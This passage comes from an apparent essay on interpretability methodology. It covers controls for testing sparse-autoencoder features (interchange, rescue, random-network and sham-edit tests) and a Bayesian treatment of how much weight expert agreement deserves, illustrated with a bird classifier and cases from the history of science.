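| 15.5 | 38.5% |
| 117.8 | 49.0% |

The rise of 1.5 points at the natural value had a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2, so there may have been no effect. The rise of 12 points at the high value was clear but smaller than the 46 points from the published method, probably because that method edits every position from the name to the end of the prompt.

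The known-name feature did no better. The model answers more accurately when a question uses a familiar name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it uses a rare name for the same game, "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, the difference was 11.2 points. Copying all the activations at one place from the familiar version into the rare version recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the known-name feature changed accuracy by −0.2 points. The feature therefore didn't carry the information that raised accuracy when all the activations were copied.

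A test that finds no effect might just be insensitive, so Che and Li also tried a direction for refusing instructions. They set it to the average value it had on prompts the model refused, and refusals rose by 29 points on 100 new prompts. The method can therefore detect effects within the natural range.

#### Interchange and rescue

For a more general test, Che and Li paired inputs that differ in the behaviour of interest. Here, c₀ is a question about a known name, and c₁ is a similar question about an unknown one. The feature has the value Z₀ on c₀ and Z₁ on c₁. Let Y(c, z) be how often the model declines on input c when the feature is set to z, and let Δ be the average difference in Y between the two unedited inputs.

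Installation copies Z₁ into the known question. If the feature is enough to produce the behaviour, the model should now decline as often as it does on the unknown question:

installation = average of [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

Removal copies Z₀ into the unknown question. If the behaviour depends on the feature, the model should now decline less often:

removal = average of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

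A result of 1 means the feature accounts for the whole difference, and 0 means it accounts for none. Together these are called interchange tests.

In a rescue experiment, researchers first make an edit at an earlier layer that changes both the feature and the behaviour. They then leave that edit in place, restore the feature to its original value at a later layer, and measure how much of the original behaviour returns. If most of it returns, the earlier edit changed the behaviour largely through the feature.

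Che and Li applied the tests to the published features and to directions they calculated by subtracting a model's average activations for known names from those for unknown names. In Pythia-70M, a very small language model, they also tested 147 features that other researchers had linked to the choice between singular and plural verbs, as in "the nurse is" and "the nurses are".

| What they edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
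|---|---|---|---|
| 147 verb-agreement features, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Calculated direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Calculated direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |

The verb-agreement features are an example of strong evidence. They account for nearly all of the difference in both directions, on nouns that were not used to choose them. Random sets with the same number of features, active about as often, changed the model's preference by 0.28–0.65 units, compared with a natural difference of 7.32. Expert knowledge also helps directly here, because English grammar specifies which verb form should follow each subject.

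The two published features account for little of the difference. With 148 pairs of questions, none of their four results was clearly different from zero. Successful steering with these features is therefore weaker evidence that the model normally uses them, though the tests could have missed a modest effect.

The Llama result is harder to interpret. Unknown names made the model decline 44.75 points more often than known ones. Installation reproduced about 40 of those points, but removal eliminated only about 3. Llama may carry the same information in several places, in which case adding it in one place would be enough to change the answer, but deleting it there would make little difference. Later parts of a model can also compensate for an earlier edit. A high removal score is therefore stronger evidence that a model uses the information than a low score is that it doesn't.

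Results on the refusal direction support this reading. Removing the direction at one position in one layer reduced refusals by 6 points, while removing it at every layer and position reduced them by 45 points. Someone who tried only the smaller edit would have concluded that the direction hardly mattered.

Results can also depend on how researchers write the new value into the model. For the verb-agreement features, Che and Li tried a second method that matched the requested values far more closely, but installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. This is presumably because the rest of the model uses the full activations, not the SAE's feature values. The experiments cover three fairly small models and a few behaviours, so the exact fractions may not carry over to larger models. The gap between steering and natural use matters more, and researchers could look for it in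 any model.

Researchers could run the same tests on the blue jay classifier. An ornithologist could help them choose pairs of photographs that differ in blueness and as little else as possible. The researchers would then copy the feature's value from each photograph in a pair to the other, and measure how much of the difference in the classifier's answers carried over.

### Interpretable features in random networks

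Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can find recognisable features even in a network that has learned nothing, so an expert's recognition of a feature before any edit does not by itself show that the model has learned the concept.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia language models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, another language model described what activated the feature, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in new text activated it. In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. Scores fell to around chance only in a control that represented each appearance of a word with new random numbers.

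Random networks can produce features that an expert recognises because text has a structure of its own. If a word always enters the network as the same numbers, even random calculations will usually leave it distinguishable from other words. An SAE can then find a feature that responds to "kidney", and a physician will recognise it. The physician is recognising a word in the input, even though the network has learned nothing about kidneys.

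A feature for one word is the easiest kind to describe, so a high score on this test is weak evidence that a model has more abstract features. Heap and colleagues did find evidence that trained and random networks differ in how abstract their features are. When they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words, the spread increased in later layers of trained models, but features in random networks were mostly active on one or a few words. Earlier studies had also found clearer differences between trained and random networks, in a one-layer language model and in models trained on chess games. The results are therefore a good reason to distrust the score, but not to think that trained networks contain only simple features.

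Korznikov and colleagues tested the reverse combination, a trained model with a partly random SAE. When they kept the SAE's directions close to random starting values, its features scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. One of these features responded to words for kindness and other good qualities. When the directions were completely random, a single feature could still identify concepts such as a text's sentiment or topic about as well as one from an ordinary SAE, with 70% accuracy at one setting.

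Directions that stay "close to random" can still learn more than the phrase might suggest. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which lets them turn by up to 37 degrees. Completely random directions were much worse at reconstructing activations. In one design, they explained about 0.58 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for the constrained directions. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, which seems right.

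The features an expert reviews also depend on the random starting values used to train the sparse autoencoder (SAE). In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only these values. In one case, with about 131,000 features, only 30% appeared in both versions. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up activations instead of a complete list of what the model uses. If an expert finds a feature meaningful, it is worth checking whether it also appears in a second SAE.

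Researchers can apply the random-network control to comparisons with expert knowledge. *InterPLM* (2024) did this for a small protein model by shuffling the values within each weight matrix and repeating the whole analysis against Swiss-Prot, a protein database that specialists maintain. The number of matches from the shuffled model provides a baseline for the number from the original.

### Which control closes which gap

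The alternative explanations call for different controls. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, recommends two controls in addition to sham edits for features that seem to represent truth. Paraphrases test whether the feature depends on wording, and matched statements with their true and false labels reversed test whether it depends on sentence form. Tests on birds or scans need equivalent controls, as well as controls for the other gaps.

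| Gap in the argument | Control | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Any edit of this size might do the same | Random directions of equal size, or random sets of similar features | The feature's name |
| The feature may track something that accompanies the concept | Inputs where the two come apart | A correlated concept that nobody thought of |
| The edit may exceed the natural range | Values copied from real inputs | The combination with the model's other activations |
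| The model may contain the information but not use it | Removal and rescue | Backup routes that hide real use |
| The pattern may come from the data and not from training | The same analysis on a network with random weights | Whether the feature affects the output |

Most of these controls don't need an expert. Experts help most with finding inputs that have one correlated concept without the other, because they know which concepts usually occur together and where the exceptions are. For the blue jay feature, an ornithologist could suggest bluebirds, which are blue without a crest, and waxwings, which have a crest but aren't blue. Experts can also help control for general damage if they judge real and sham edits without knowing which are which.

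None of these controls tests whether the claim about the world is true. Huang gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. A model that copies the name is faithful to the passage but wrong about who holds the office now. Similarly, a model may really rely on a particular feature of a mushroom to decide that it is edible, and a mycologist may agree with the rule. If both learned it from the same mistaken field guide, the mushroom could still be poisonous.

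## When expert agreement is independent evidence

If a mycologist and a mushroom classifier both learned from the same field guide that white gills are a sign of poison, the mycologist's agreement adds almost no evidence beyond the guide. If the mycologist had tested white-gilled mushrooms for toxins, the agreement would be strong evidence for the rule.

What the field-guide reader lacks is independence. Let H be the hypothesis, here that white gills are a sign of poison. An expert's verdict is independent of a model's result if, given whether H is true, the verdict doesn't depend on the process that produced the result. Write E for a verdict that supports H, R for a result that supports H, and a vertical bar for "given". Then:

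P(E and R | H) = P(E | H) × P(R | H)

P(E and R | not H) = P(E | not H) × P(R | not H)

The lower equation fails if the model and the mycologist learned from the same field guide. If H is false and the model has the rule anyway, the guide probably contains the mistake, which makes the mycologist more likely to repeat it.

Independent sources can be closely correlated. The readings of two good thermometers rise and fall together because the temperature does. The thermometers are independent if, at any fixed temperature, an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely.

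Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call this conditional probabilistic independence, and also require each piece of evidence to support H on its own. They stress that this independence is relative to a hypothesis. The shared guide undermines the mycologist's agreement as evidence about poison, but not as evidence that the classifier has learned the guide's rule, which someone who knows the guide well is qualified to judge.

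### How much a yes is worth

An expert's yes is strong evidence if the expert would probably have said no had H been false. The likelihood ratio measures this:

LR = P(yes | H) / P(yes | not H)

The likelihood ratio applies to odds, so the prior probability (the probability before the verdict) has to be converted first. A probability of 0.2 equals odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which convert back into a probability. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged. When verdicts are conditionally independent, multiplying their ratios gives the combined ratio.

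Experts are sometimes wrong, and Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, offer a simple model of a source that may be unreliable. With probability r, the expert is fully reliable and says yes exactly when the claim is true. Otherwise the answer has nothing to do with the truth, and the expert says yes with probability a. So

P(yes | H) = r + (1 − r)a

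P(yes | not H) = (1 − r)a

LR = 1 + r / ((1 − r)a)

When an expert says no, the likelihood ratio is (1 − r)(1 − a) / (1 − (1 − r)a). *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) combines the answers of any number of independent experts by multiplying the odds by the yes ratio for each yes and by the no ratio for each no.

The table applies these formulas to a claim with a prior of 0.2 and experts with r = 0.6. The numbers are only illustrative.

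| Verdicts | a | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes | 0.05 | 31 | 0.89 |
| One yes | 0.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| One yes | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.40 |
| One no | 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.06 |
| One no | 0.9 | 1/16 | 0.015 |
| Two independent yeses | 0.5 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Two yeses, one expert repeating the other | 0.5 | 4 | 0.50 |

A high value of *a* means the expert can come up with an explanation for almost any result. Approval from such an expert is weak evidence, but an objection is very strong evidence because it is so rare. Researchers who report only a lenient expert's approvals leave out the more informative answers.

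A second expert's agreement adds some evidence unless that expert is certain to have copied the first. If the chance of copying is one half, the combined ratio is 6 and the posterior is 0.6. Philosophers dispute a related question, whether a layperson should go by the number of experts on each side when experts disagree. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that this is often a bad idea, but rejects a general principle in Goldman's *Experts* (2001) that experts who aren't independent add no weight. In the simple model, Coady is right unless the copying is certain.

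Asking the same expert again can also help. Bovens and Hartmann assume that an unreliable source answers at random each time, so two yeses in a row suggest that the source isn't guessing. Let r be the probability that a source is reliable, and a the probability that an unreliable source says yes. With r = 0.6 and a = 0.5, a second yes from the same expert raises the likelihood ratio from 4 to 7, while a yes from a second, independent expert raises it to 16. But two yeses from one expert are stronger evidence than one yes from each of two experts when 2(1 − r)(1 − a) is greater than 1. With r and a both at 0.2, the ratio is 7.25 for one expert and 5.06 for two.

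This result probably applies better to faulty instruments than to people. Claveau's *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* criticizes the assumption that unreliable sources behave like randomizers. A specialist with a mistaken theory will give the same wrong answer every time, so a second yes from that specialist adds no evidence.

### How surprising was the nutcracker?

When Stevens and colleagues suppressed the "blue feathers" feature, the classifier's label could have moved from "Blue Jay" to any of 199 other species. If an ornithologist would have accepted k of those as sensible results of removing the blue, a label switched at random would have had a k/199 chance of being acceptable.

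The more serious alternative is general damage, which would probably move the label to a similar species that an ornithologist would often accept. The table compares both possibilities with a feature that really represents blue. The random-switch figures follow from the number of species, but those for damage and the blue feature are illustrative guesses.

| Species accepted | Random switch | Damage | True blue feature | LR, blue against random | LR, blue against damage |
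|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 10% | 40% | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 5% | 60% | 80% | 16 | 1.3 |
| 60 | 30% | 95% | 98% | 3.3 | 1.03 |

If an ornithologist would have accepted any of ten species, their agreement is good evidence that the switch wasn't random, but hardly any evidence that it wasn't caused by damage to the model. The test is much more informative if only one species counts as a success, even though a feature that really represents blue would then fail more often than not.

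A better ornithologist wouldn't solve the problem. In Bovens and Hartmann's full model, the expert judges a consequence of the hypothesis instead of the hypothesis itself. The consequence holds with probability p if H is true and q if it is false, and the ratio becomes

LR = (rp + (1 − r)a) / (rq + (1 − r)a)

Suppose damage is the only alternative, with p = 0.8 and q = 0.6 from the middle row of the table. If r = 0.6 and a = 0.5, one yes from an ornithologist raises a prior of 0.2 to only 0.23. A yes from an infallible ornithologist would raise it to 0.25.

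The switch to Clark's nutcracker, a grey, black and white bird, supports the explanation that the edit removed blue. The classifier's labels also include the Florida Jay, which is blue and has no crest. If the edit had removed a crest feature and left blue intact, the Florida Jay would have been a natural replacement. A damaged classifier that still detected blue might well have chosen it too. How strongly the switch supports the blue explanation depends on which species ranked second before the edit, which researchers could read from the classifier's original scores. If Clark's nutcracker was already second, damage would explain the result just as well.

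### Why it helps to state the prediction first

Stevens and colleagues formed a hypothesis about the feature before suppressing it, but they don't report naming a replacement species in advance. If an ornithologist had written down "Clark's nutcracker" beforehand, the table row for a single accepted species would apply. An ornithologist judging the result afterwards may sincerely believe that few other species would have been acceptable, but nobody can check this. A knowledgeable person can find a shared bill shape, habitat or posture for almost any replacement.

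Writing a prediction down in advance fixes the list of acceptable results so that nobody can lengthen it later. Even a list of ten species is better than an unrecorded list of unknown length.

A prediction that comes true can also be weak evidence when a rival theory predicts the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* describes a case from 1961, when the biochemist Peter Mitchell proposed that mitochondria use a difference in proton concentration across a membrane to make ATP, the molecule that powers many cell processes. Most biochemists were looking for a chemical intermediate instead. Mitchell soon showed that working mitochondria do expel protons, as his proposal predicted. Critics replied that this might be a side effect of respiration, and that the unknown intermediate might still drive ATP production.

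In 1974 Efraim Racker and Walther Stoeckenius built artificial membranes that contained the ATP-making enzyme and a light-driven proton pump from a bacterium. The membranes made ATP when exposed to light, even though they had no respiratory enzymes to supply a chemical intermediate. The philosopher Marcel Weber calls this a severe test, meaning one that Mitchell's hypothesis would very probably have failed if it were false.

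The nutcracker result resembles Mitchell's expelled protons, because the main rival hypothesis predicts something similar. The encyclopedia also raises a problem with severity. A single laboratory experiment has no observable error rate, so it's unclear what "very probably" refers to. This is less of a problem for model edits, because researchers can run a thousand sham edits on the same photograph and count how many produce a species on the ornithologist's list. The proportion that do is an estimate of q, which was a guess in the table above.

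### More birds, and a patch of sand

Stevens and colleagues give three more examples of bird edits. Suppressing a "yellow feathers" feature changed a Tropical Kingbird to a Gray Kingbird, which has a grey chest. Suppressing a feature for a black necklace changed a Canada Warbler to a Wilson's Warbler, which has no necklace. Suppressing a "red feathers" feature changed a Purple Finch to a Field Sparrow, which has similar wing bands but no red.

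The researchers chose the features by hand rather than at random, and don't say how many other edits they tried, so four sensible results aren't necessarily better evidence than one. If simply damaging the classifier produced an acceptable species 60% of the time, ten attempts would yield at least four good examples about 95% of the time. The two kingbirds are also close relatives, as are the two warblers, so a damaged classifier might easily confuse the species within each pair.

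Repeated approvals can suggest that a judge is unreliable. Bovens and Hartmann show that a second positive report, on a different consequence of the same hypothesis, can lower confidence in the hypothesis. Suppose a judge has a 30% chance of being reliable (r = 0.3) and, if unreliable, approves 90% of the time (a = 0.9). Suppose also that edits give the predicted kind of result 40% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 20% if it is false. One approval raises a prior of 0.2 to 0.214, but a second lowers it to 0.210, because two approvals suggest that this judge approves of everything. The effect is small here, but it's a good reason to include some results that a competent judge should reject.

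In a separate experiment, Stevens and colleagues used a classifier that labels each patch of a scene, and suppressed a "sand" feature in every patch of a picture. The labels on the sand patches changed to "earth, ground" and "water", which the researchers call good second choices if "sand" is unavailable. Damage to the classifier would also produce this change. But the other patches kept their labels even though they were edited too, which seems to be evidence against general damage.

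The stable labels on patches without sand may be weaker evidence than they look. If suppressing the feature meant setting it to zero, the edit did nothing to patches where it was already zero. Their stable labels would then show that the feature responds to little besides sand, not that the rest of the model can withstand an edit of this size. A sham edit on the sandy patches would test for damage more directly. In another picture, suppressing a "car" feature also removed a van, so the feature is probably broader than its name.

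### Shared textbooks

Even with clear predictions and sham edits, the expert and the model may have learned from the same source. CLIP learned from captioned images, and many people who caption bird photographs probably take the names from field guides that ornithologists also use. Language models learn directly from textbooks, review articles and public databases.

Stegenga and Menon call a shared step like this an inferential bottleneck. Their example is the 1944 paper in which Avery, MacLeod and McCarty argued that DNA carries hereditary traits between bacteria. They had six kinds of evidence, including the active substance's chemical composition, molecular weight, absorption of ultraviolet light and response to various enzymes, but all six came from samples purified by the same method. Critics pointed out that the samples might contain up to 5% undetected protein, and that the protein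 might be what carried the traits. The conclusion was correct, but the agreement among the six kinds of evidence was weaker support for it than it seemed.

A shared source doesn't always matter. Stegenga and Menon argue that a common assumption is harmless if it is well enough established, as wave optics is for microscopes. If a physician and a model both learned the heart's location from the same textbook, they can still check each other on harder questions. A shared source is a problem for claims that might plausibly be wrong, which tend to be the ones researchers most want to check.

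Shared mistakes can reveal that a model and an expert relied on a common source. A teacher who suspects two students of copying learns much more from an odd mistake they share than from their correct answers. Researchers could collect reference entries that specialists have since corrected and check whether the model and the expert repeat the old versions. Some shared mistakes arise independently, since two similar sparrows can confuse both a person and a classifier. An arbitrary mistake, such as a misprinted measurement, is better evidence of a common source.

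Researchers can reduce the problem by using facts that specialists established after the model's training data was collected, or new measurements that no textbook contains. If the model is small enough to retrain, they can also remove the suspect source from the data and train it again. If the feature and the effect of editing it are still there, that source wasn't responsible, although other texts may contain the same information.

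### Choosing features with the answer key

Agreement also loses its value when researchers use the same expert labels to find a feature and to score it. Suppose they have ten photographs, five with blue birds, and look for an SAE feature that is active on exactly those five. If each feature were randomly on or off for each photograph, about one in 1,024 would match all ten labels. The SAE in the blue jay case has 24,576 features, so about 24 of them would match by chance.

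The chance that even one of the 24 features would match again on ten new photographs is about 2%. Real features don't behave like coin tosses, and most are inactive on most images, so the exact numbers would differ. The remedy is still to choose the feature with one set of cases, score it on another, and report how many candidates there were.

New cases don't help if their labels have the same bias as the old ones. If the labellers always called a bird "blue" when it appeared against a clear sky, a feature for sky could pass as a feature for blue birds on both the old and new cases. Scoring the feature against labels from different people, or against measurements of the feathers, would be a better check.

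Selection can begin before anyone looks for a particular feature. Stevens and colleagues tried three sparsity settings and three learning rates for their SAEs, and chose among them by inspecting the resulting features. They then used an interactive tool to look for interpretable features. Both steps are reasonable ways to find something worth testing, and neither determined which species the classifier would choose after an edit. But the researchers chose an SAE whose features they recognized, so the share of features people recognize is partly a result of that choice.

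*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) argues that this affects the whole field. Probes need labels, and many other methods begin with a concept that people have named. Such methods are good at finding where a model's concepts overlap with human ones, so their success is little evidence of how large the overlap is. The paper suggests that models may also use distinctions that no human concept describes. It leaves open how common these are, and its argument that there are more possible distinctions than descriptions doesn't settle whether trained models use them. Still, because models may use such distinctions, an expert's failure to recognize a feature is weak evidence that the feature is meaningless.

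Researchers can select experts as well as features. Robertson describes a version of this in American courts, called "expert mining", in which one side consults many experts and discloses only the most favourable opinion. With r = 0.6 and a = 0.5, each expert has a 20% chance of endorsing a false claim, so if a team asks five independent experts, there is a 67% chance that at least one will endorse it. Someone told only that an expert said yes would use a likelihood ratio of 4, when the correct ratio for "at least one of five said yes" is about 1.5. One proposal would require each side in court to disclose how many experts it consulted, and research papers could easily do the same.

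### Language models as judges

Specialists are expensive, so researchers may use a language model to judge whether thousands of edits make sense. But the judge has probably learned from many of the same texts as the model under test, and if researchers also used it to name the features, it is evaluating labels it produced.

Using several judges may not help much. Three independent judges with a likelihood ratio of 4 each would have a combined ratio of 64. If the three learned the same mistakes from the same texts, the combined ratio could be as low as 4. We can't tell from their agreement whether the true value is closer to 4 or 64.

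Because a model judge is inexpensive to run, researchers can measure its likelihood ratio instead of assuming one. They can give it a mixture of real and sham edits, without revealing which are which, and count how often it approves of each. If it approves of 84% of the real edits and 70% of the shams, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2, which makes approval weak evidence that an edit did more than a sham would. This doesn't test whether the judge shares the other model's mistakes, so specialists also need to check a sample of its verdicts, preferably including cases where common textbooks are out of date or where a laboratory has measured the answer.

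### Hacking's argument from coincidence

In *Representing and Intervening*, the philosopher Ian Hacking gave a well-known account of why agreement between independent methods can be so convincing. His example is small dots called dense bodies, which appear in blood platelets under a low-powered electron microscope. The dots might have been real structures in the cell or artifacts of the microscope.

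To find out, microscopists put slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, so they could find the same piece of cell again. They photographed it with the electron microscope, then stained it and used a fluorescence microscope. The dots appeared in the same arrangement under both. Electron transmission and fluorescence are, in Hacking's words, "essentially unrelated chunks of physics", and it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both kept producing identical patterns that weren't in the cell. Hacking's mentor Richard Skaer had expected to prove that the dots were artifacts, but changed his mind within five minutes of examining the finished pictures.

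The grid supports a further argument. Its makers draw it large in ink, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. Many kinds of microscope then show the same letters the makers drew. People know what the microscope should show because they put it there, as with a planted answer in a test of a model.

Much of the argument's strength comes from how detailed the patterns are. Five dots can be arranged in 100 positions in about 75 million ways, so two processes that scattered dots at random would almost never produce the same arrangement. An expert's yes or no about a single edit is much less detailed. An ornithologist could get closer to Hacking's case by predicting, before the edit, the label that each of 20 photographs will have afterward, including some whose labels shouldn't change.

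Agreement between experts can be especially strong evidence when their shared prediction is an unlikely one. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology*, examines how a less plausible report from several independent witnesses may deserve more confidence than a more plausible one. Two ornithologists who separately name the same obscure sparrow are less likely to have matched by guessing than two who name the most common one.

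#### Objections

Hacking says that the argument isn't conclusive, and the history of the mesosome shows why. Microscopists saw this pouch-like structure in bacteria after preparing their samples in various ways. *Defending Robustness* (1994) describes how, for 15 years, they took such pictures as evidence that it existed, before concluding that the preparation had created it. According to Stegenga and Menon, one early investigator had used both electron and light microscopes, which rely on different physics, but the observations shared a technique for preparing samples. Similarly, six ornithologists who approve of an edit are not six independent checks on the name "blue feathers" if the researchers gave all of them that name.

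Even without a bottleneck, two pieces of evidence can each support a hypothesis and together count against it. Stegenga and Menon imagine a detective whose suspects are half from La Jolla and half from elsewhere. The murderer has blond hair and type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood. Among the others, both figures are 40%. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%. The tests for hair and blood are unrelated, but the traits are related among the suspects. The example is contrived, as Stegenga and Menon admit, but it shows why using different methods doesn't justify multiplying the ratios.

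Van Fraassen (2001) raises a deeper objection in *Constructive Empiricism Now*. A rainbow is visible to many people and cameras, but there is no coloured arch in the sky. Van Fraassen calls such things "public hallucinations" and proposes that people can think of microscope images in a similar way, without believing that there are matching objects. Someone who sees a tree reflected in water can also look at the tree and compare the two. Van Fraassen argues that people can't make this comparison with a microscope image, so they only postulate that it matches an object.

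The grid arguably comes close to allowing such a check, since its makers saw the letters before shrinking them. The objection is stronger for features inside a model. Nobody can look at a concept of blue in the classifier and compare it with its name, the way an ornithologist can look at a jay's feathers. Two methods may both find a "blue feathers" feature because blue feathers are common in the photographs, even if the classifier doesn't use that feature. Their agreement would be stable and public, like a rainbow, but it wouldn't settle whether the classifier uses the feature.

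The philosopher Robert Hudson doubts that agreement between methods is worth much, and thinks scientists should rely on the most reliable method they have and ignore weaker ones. Stegenga, reviewing Hudson's book *Seeing Things* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, replies with a medical example. A small randomized trial finds that a drug lowers the risk of death by 2%, while ten large studies of a less trusted kind find that it raises the risk by 1%. A physician would be foolish to ignore the ten studies. The reply is convincing, provided that the ten studies don't all share the same bias.

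Hudson also recommends what he calls targeted testing, looking for evidence that can distinguish between the remaining hypotheses. For the blue jay, a second ornithologist's approval would do little to show whether the edit acted on a blue feature or caused general damage. Running the same edit on a Florida Jay would help more, because an edit to a real blue feature should change that label too, while a sham edit of equal size should usually leave it unchanged.

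## How to ask experts so that their answers count

Bee researchers traditionally identify bumblebees from pinned specimens. In *Quantifying effectiveness and best practices for bumblebee identification from photographs*, Colgan, Hatfield and colleagues (2024) obtained independent identifications of 486 bees from specimens and from photographs. The two matched for 95.1% of the bees. Treating the specimen labels as ground truth would mean counting the other 4.9% as errors in the photo labels.

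Colgan and colleagues sent 23 of the 24 disputed specimens to another expert, who agreed with the specimen label on 11 and the photo label on 10, and gave a new answer for two. They estimate that each set of labels was wrong about 2.5% of the time, so roughly half of the apparent errors in the photo labels were errors in the specimen labels used as the standard.

Researchers can estimate the error in an ornithologist's judgments of model edits before relying on them, as they would with a measuring instrument. The simplest ways are to ask two experts the same question and to ask one expert the same question twice.

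### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two ornithologists judge whether each of 100 edits produced a sensible species, and they agree on 80. If both say yes 70% of the time, they would often agree even if neither looked at the photographs. Both would say yes to 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the edits and no to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, for a total of 58%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The ornithologists' kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling* follows the usual convention, in which 0.41–0.60 is "moderate" agreement and 0.61–0.80 is "substantial".

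The same 80% agreement would be much worse if both ornithologists said yes 90% of the time. Chance agreement would then be 82% and kappa would be −0.11. Each would have rejected ten edits, but never the same one, so researchers could learn very little from their rejections.

Lower raw agreement can also go with a higher kappa. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers independently judged descriptions of 40 SAE features. They agreed on 92.5% of pass-or-fail decisions, with a kappa of 0.83. On another set of labels they agreed 70% of the time, but kappa was still 0.58 because chance agreement was only about 29%.

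Experts also disagree with themselves. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) asked chemists at the drug company Novartis to choose one molecule from each pair they were shown. In two preliminary rounds, some pairs appeared more than once. The chemists' agreement with their own earlier choices averaged a kappa of about 0.6, although one chemist gave the same answers every time. Agreement between chemists was lower, at 0.40 and 0.32 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two people.

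*Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* reports a similar gap on a different scale, where 1 means identical selections. Chemists' selections had an average similarity of 0.52 to their own earlier ones and 0.28 to their colleagues'. This suggests that chemists have fairly stable preferences that other chemists don't share. Asking one chemist repeatedly would average out careless answers but keep that chemist's preferences, so researchers need several chemists as well as repeated questions.

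Inconsistency alone can make experts' judgments much less accurate. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe a 1970 study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's answers. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians. The formulas contained no information that the clinicians lacked, but they always gave the same answer for the same scores.

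### How label errors change a score

Label errors lower an edit's score in the same way as a model's. Suppose an edit gives the right result on 90% of yes-or-no questions and the expert labels are right on 85%. If the errors are unrelated, the edit will match the labels in

0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78

or 78% of cases.

Differences between edits shrink too. An edit that is right 60% of the time would match the same labels in 57% of cases, so a real gap of 30 points would look like 21. Researchers who know the accuracy of the labels, q, can estimate an edit's true accuracy, p, from its observed agreement, A:

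p = (A + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

With A = 0.78 and q = 0.85, this gives 0.90 again. The correction turns each point of error in A into 1.4 points of error in p. It fails if the model and the expert tend to make mistakes on the same difficult images.

A single accuracy figure can hide which mistakes an expert makes. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies that compared dermatologists' diagnoses with tissue results. Dermatologists recognised 78.6% of melanomas and correctly identified 75.2% of other growths as not melanoma. At these rates, if they examined 100 growths that included 10 melanomas, they would label about 30 as melanoma and be wrong about 22 of those. A classifier edited to be perfect on this set would disagree with the dermatologists on about 24 growths.

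Those error rates may not apply to ordinary patients, because most of the studies selected growths that already looked suspicious. Some also used follow-up or expert consensus to establish that a growth was harmless. Researchers who need an error rate for their own experts should therefore measure it on images like those in their experiment.

### Choosing the experts

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in professional judgement, while Klein studied skilled intuition in people such as firefighters. They expected to disagree, but settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them, usually through practice with good feedback. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that there has been a consensus since the 1990s on the more general idea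 that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

Nurses in intensive care for newborns can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. Long-term political forecasters don't meet the first condition, and in a large study by Tetlock they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who often felt that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician examined their tongues without washing between patients, which spread the disease and made the predictions come true. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy in such cases, because a mistaken intuition feels the same as a skilled one.

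Most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. Ornithologists learn from seeing real birds and finding out what they were, but almost nobody has had feedback on what a classifier should answer when someone suppresses one of its features. It's therefore safer to ask an ornithologist "Which of these species looks most like a blue jay in everything except colour?" than "Is this what the model should have done?"

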